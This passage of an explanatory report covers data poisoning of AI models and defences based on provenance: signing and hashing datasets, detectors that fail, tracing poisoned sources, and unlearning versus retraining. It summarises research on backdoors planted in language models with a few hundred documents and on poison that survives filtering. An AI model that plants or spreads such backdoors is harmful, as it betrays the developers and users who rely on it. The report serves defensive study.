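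These results don't show that 250 documents would be enough for every purpose. Gibberish is easy to measure but probably not what most attackers want, and many current models are much larger than 13 billion parameters. In a related experiment, further training on clean data slowly weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language. Still, when Souly and colleagues fine-tuned finished models, the attack's success again depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. Fine-tuning sets are much smaller, so a developer has a better chance of vouching for every item.

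Developers can also search the content for poison, but this is unreliable. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) reports that poisoning can survive such filtering even when the defender knows the exact method and target of the attack. Many detectors compare new data with a small set of examples that the developer believes to be clean. According to *SAGE* (2026), earlier research found that five detectors of this type failed when less than 1% of this set was poisoned. One detector did worse than guessing with a single poisoned image among 100.

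Provenance could be very useful for that small set. The insurer can't inspect 100,000 cars, but its own staff could photograph and label 100 of them, sign the results and store the signed copy outside the main database. A detector would then have a reference set that neither the garages nor an intruder in the database could easily alter.

### Signing and checking at scale

Hashing takes little computation even for very large datasets. The images listed in LAION-5B take up several hundred terabytes. At 500 megabytes a second, one processor core would take about a week to hash 300 terabytes, and 100 cores would take less than two hours. The five billion hashes would take up 160 gigabytes, less than a thousandth of the size of the images.

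Checking the data every time a model trains on it is harder, because the check can slow down expensive graphics processors. In *Sentry*, Gan and Ghodsi (2025) moved the hashing onto the graphics processor and tested the system on 50,000 small pictures and about 40,000 short texts.

| | Pictures | Texts |
|---|---|---|
| Share of data-loading time spent on checks, ordinary processor | 41% | 76% |
| Share with Sentry | 13% | 5% |
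| Speed-up of the whole data-loading process | Up to 27 times | Up to 10 times |
| Extra storage | 6.5% | 5% |

Sentry's speed-up comes partly from faster hashing and partly from moving other work, such as resizing pictures, to the graphics processor. Each picture was only 32 pixels wide, so a developer with full-size photographs should measure the overhead again.

Training programs shuffle their data, but an ordinary hash of a whole dataset depends on the order of the examples. Sentry instead adds up the hashes of the individual examples. In a simplified version, three examples have the hashes 7, 12 and 9, and the program keeps the remainder after dividing their total by 16. The total is 28 and the remainder is 12 in any order. The program can keep a separate total for each data supplier and compare it with the supplier's signed value.

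The totals are complete only after the program has loaded every example once, and by then the model has already learned from the examples. If a total doesn't match, the developer has to discard that training run. Checking all the data before training avoids this waste but leaves time for someone to alter the data after the check. A developer with a long run could reasonably do both. Sentry also assumes that the suppliers are honest.

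*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from an industry group, the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends signing as early as possible and verifying again immediately before use. It advises developers to sign one manifest that lists every file's hash, because separate signatures make it easier to mix up files from different versions. CoSAI wrote the guidance for finished models but says the same approach can apply to datasets. This fits the NSA guide's advice to sign each revision of the data.

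CoSAI describes three levels of maturity. At the lowest, a signature shows who made a model and that nobody has changed it. At the next, signatures link the model to the things it was built from. At the highest, the signed record also describes how the developer made the model, and software can reject a model that breaks the user's rules, for instance because it was trained on untrusted data.

Provenance practices seem to be further along for models than for datasets. NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue since March 2025.

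A signed record that names a dataset is only the developer's claim to have used it. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) proposes a zero-knowledge proof that a model was fine-tuned on a particular committed dataset. They report that producing the proof takes about 17 to 31 seconds per training step, so the proof for a 1,000-step run would take roughly five to nine hours.

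### Can a developer trace the bad source?

Advocates of provenance often argue that it helps after an attack, because the developer can find the bad source and remove it. Researchers have had considerable success at finding poisoned data. *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2022) starts with a single wrong answer caused by an attack. Its program groups the training examples by their effect on the model, then repeatedly rules out groups that did not contribute to the error until only the poisoned examples remain.

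In tests on six types of poisoning, using models that classify images or detect malicious software, at least 98.4% of the examples the program flagged were poisoned, and it found at least 96.8% of the poisoned examples. The program doesn't identify who supplied the examples, so the developer needs a provenance record to find out.

Suppose the insurer's model calls an obvious scratch severe damage, and the program flags 400 labels. If the record shows that 390 came from one garage and the other ten from ten different garages, the insurer has good reason to question the first garage and little reason to accuse the rest. Even the 390 labels don't prove fraud, since the garage may have misunderstood the instructions or had its signing key stolen. *TraceGuard* (2026), which describes a filter for poisoned data, warns against treating the removal of someone's data as proof of malicious intent.

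Tracing can also work when the developer never sees the data. In federated learning, many participants train a shared model on their own devices and send in only their updates. *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that starts from a misclassified input and identifies the participants responsible. It worked on five standard datasets, including against attackers who tried to evade it. Existing defenses that act during training had often done poorly when many participants were malicious or when participants' data differed greatly.

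Both methods start from an error that somebody has noticed and recognised as suspicious, so they can't trace a backdoor that nobody has triggered. Shan and colleagues' method also needs the complete training set, so a developer who deletes the data after training to save space, or keeps only the hashes, can't use it.

### Removing the poison from the model

Deleting bad data from the database doesn't change a model that has already learned from it. Retraining the model without that data can help, but it can fail if some of the bad data was missed. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* (2024) describes experiments in which 1% of the training data had been manipulated, and retraining without 80% of the manipulated examples did not remove the harm. In the insurer's dataset, this would be like finding 800 of the 1,000 false labels and still having a poisoned model after retraining.

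A provenance record could help the insurer remove the other 200. If all 1,000 false labels came from one garage, the insurer can delete everything that garage supplied, including the false labels that no detector found. If the garage supplied 5,000 labels in total, the insurer also loses 4,000 correct ones, or 4% of its dataset, but that is probably worthwhile to remove all the false ones.

Deleting poisoned data by source only works if the attacker used few identities. If someone planted 250 documents on 250 unrelated websites, the provenance record would accurately list 250 different sources, and deleting the ones the developer had identified would leave the others in the dataset. Provenance is therefore more useful for cleaning up a dataset from a few dozen known suppliers than one from the open web.

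Retraining a large model is expensive, so researchers have tried "unlearning", which adjusts a finished model to remove the influence of particular examples, with poor results so far. Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2025), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested several practical methods against several kinds of poisoning. They found that the methods failed to remove the effects and concluded that unlearning currently offers limited benefit over retraining. *MUBox* (2025) found that success varied greatly with the type and setting of the attack, even though its tests assumed that the developer had already identified the poisoned data.

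Some results are more encouraging. In the *Corrective Machine Unlearning* experiments, one method removed a simple backdoor when the researchers had identified only 10% of the poisoned examples. *Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) improved on that method and reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. A developer who tries unlearning should test afterwards whether the attack still works.

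For now, the insurer would do better to delete the garage's data and retrain its model. If it has kept earlier versions with signed records of their training data, it can use the last version from before the garage joined while it retrains. Pointers like VAMP's would also show which other models the insurer had built from the poisoned one, which may have inherited the fault.
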